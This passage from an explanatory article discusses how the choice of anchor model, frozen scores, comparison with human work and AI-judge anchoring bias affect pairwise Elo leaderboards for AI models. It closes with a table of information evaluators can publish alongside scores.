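Middling models worked best as anchors, and the strongest and weakest worked worst. When OpenAI's o3 was the anchor, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, according to one judge. If two models both lose to the anchor on a prompt, the result doesn't show which of the two is better. A very weak anchor causes the same problem because nearly every model beats it.

With that judge, o3 Mini was the best anchor in this respect. Two models compared against it got different results 61% of the time on average. The other 39% were ties, which don't help rank the two models. With o3 as the anchor, 55% were ties.

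The correlation between the anchor's ranking and the ranking from all pairs depended on the choice of anchor. It varied most for one judge, from 0.766 with the worst anchor to 0.957 with the best. At those correlations, the worst anchor ordered about 27 of the 231 pairs of models differently than the ranking from all pairs did, and the best about 5.

These judges were AI models, and their rankings did not agree closely with people's. Even when the judges compared every pair, their rankings had a correlation of between 0.33 and 0.51 with Arena's ranking from human votes. The reason for avoiding an extreme anchor should apply to human voters too, because it depends on which models win, regardless of who judges, though the size of the benefit could differ.

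The ties also increase the number of prompts an evaluator needs. Suppose one model is better than another on 55% of the prompts that don't produce a tie. Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that the evaluator needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. With 39% ties, that means 1,012 prompts in total, more than the 750 in the benchmark. The researchers therefore recommend comparing every pair directly when there are only two or three models. With three models, this takes no more comparisons than using an outside anchor.

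When an anchor is necessary, a small trial can help choose it. Results from at least three models on 10 prompts predicted fairly well which anchors would produce fewer ties, with a correlation above 0.86.

An anchor model that starts in the middle of the pool becomes weak by comparison as the pool improves. The evaluator then has to replace it, which could break the scale. To link the old and new anchors, the evaluator can test the same models against both for one round. Suppose the old anchor is at 1000 and a model beats it 70% of the time but beats the new anchor only 43% of the time. The model is about 147 Elo points above the old anchor and 49 below the new one, so the new anchor should start at about 1196. If results from several other models give similar figures, the evaluator can be more confident in that score. If one model's results imply 1196 and another's imply 1100, a single strength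 per model doesn't describe the results well, and no starting score will make the two scales agree.

### Freezing scores or comparing with human work

An evaluator can also keep new models from changing old scores by never recalculating those scores. Artificial Analysis uses frozen Elo scores in its overall index for this reason.

A frozen score still depends on the pool as it was when the evaluator calculated it, though. In the earlier example of models M and N, M scored 1316 before the strong model S arrived. If the evaluator froze that score and tested N only after S had joined, N would get about 1322 and lead M by 6 points. Recalculating both scores together gives N a lead of about 21. A frozen score also preserves any luck in the first set of votes. Frozen scores are useful as a historical record, but recalculated scores are better for comparing two models today.

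Comparing models with human work can give more durable ratings. In OpenAI's GDPval, a test based on real professional tasks, experts compare a model's work with a human professional's work on the same task. Adding new models doesn't change the saved human work or earlier models' results against it. A result such as "preferred to a professional's work 40% of the time" is also easier to interpret than an Elo score of 1250.

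Comparison with human work becomes less informative as models improve, for the same reason that o3 made a poor anchor. If a model wins 196 of 200 comparisons with human work, it is about 676 Elo points ahead. One more loss would reduce the lead to 636. At that level, the test can barely distinguish two excellent models, and comparing them directly would work better. Human judges may also change their standards after seeing better AI output, so an evaluator still needs them to judge some old pairs again.

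### Do AI judges avoid the problem?

An AI judge that stays the same and grades each answer separately isn't affected by fatigue or by memory of the last answer. But evaluators sometimes put extra information in the judge's prompt. For example, a company might include the previous draft's grade when it has a judge grade a revised text.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI judges to score 20 texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. Some prompts included a note that the text was a revision, with an attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers had picked that score at random from below the pass mark and had not changed the text.

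Seven of the eight judges gave lower ratings on average when the note was present. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41, while Llama 3.1 8B's hardly changed. Claude passed the texts 22 percentage points less often. The result looks like human anchoring, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the earlier score, because the note also mentioned a revision and an attempt. The experiment also tested only low scores, so it doesn't show whether a high earlier score would raise a rating.

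Telling the judge to ignore an earlier result in its prompt failed in one case and worked in another. GPT-4.1's rating of one summary fell by 0.43 points without this warning and by 0.46 with it. When GPT-4.1 sorted a company's messages into three categories, a wrong earlier label reduced its accuracy from 76% to 68%, but with the warning its accuracy was 74% whether or not the label was there. Leaving the earlier result out of the prompt is safer. This matters for linking because a judge that can see an answer's old score doesn't give an independent second rating.

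*The Judge is Part of the Experiment* found that other answers in the prompt can also move a rating, and in different directions for different judges. Even without other answers, its judges had trouble with the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, four open models gave an average of 3.91 to answers known to be correct and 2.32 to answers known to be wrong. When the prompt included the correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, so the gap more than doubled. The paper recommends reporting what each judge saw, giving each judge's results separately and checking the scale with answers of known quality.

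AI judges remove some causes of drift but create others. When a vendor retires a judge model, its replacement may be stricter or prefer a different style. As with human judges, the remedy is to have the old and new judges grade the same saved answers, preferably before the old one becomes unavailable.

### What to publish with a score

Readers can work out why a rating moved only if the evaluator publishes more than the rating. Six kinds of information would answer most of their questions:

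| Information | What it should include | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Pool | Every model whose results affect the score, including retired models and near copies | See whether the competition has changed |
| Dates | When each model answered and when people judged the answers | Match a change to a release or a new rule |
| Anchor | Its exact version and fixed score, or the rule that sets the zero point | Recognise an origin shift |
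| Sampling | How the evaluator chose prompts and pairs, and how often each pair met | Find weak links and uneven weights |
| Raw pairwise results | Wins, losses, ties and "both are bad" votes for each pair | Recalculate with an earlier pool or a rule that ignores copies |
| Repeated items | Old and new judgments of the same saved outputs | Measure a judgment shift |

Raw pairwise results are the most useful addition for a leaderboard that already collects votes, because they cost almost nothing to publish. For the hypothetical chatbot whose average fell from 65% to 45%, they would show that it still beat its original rivals 70% and 60% of the time. To find out whether voters have become harder to please, the evaluator has to pay for repeated judgments, including absolute ones.

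If the evaluator publishes the prompts behind the repeated answers, developers could train new models on those prompts, which would make the models look better than they are. The evaluator can keep the prompts secret and still publish how the repeated answers' ratings changed.
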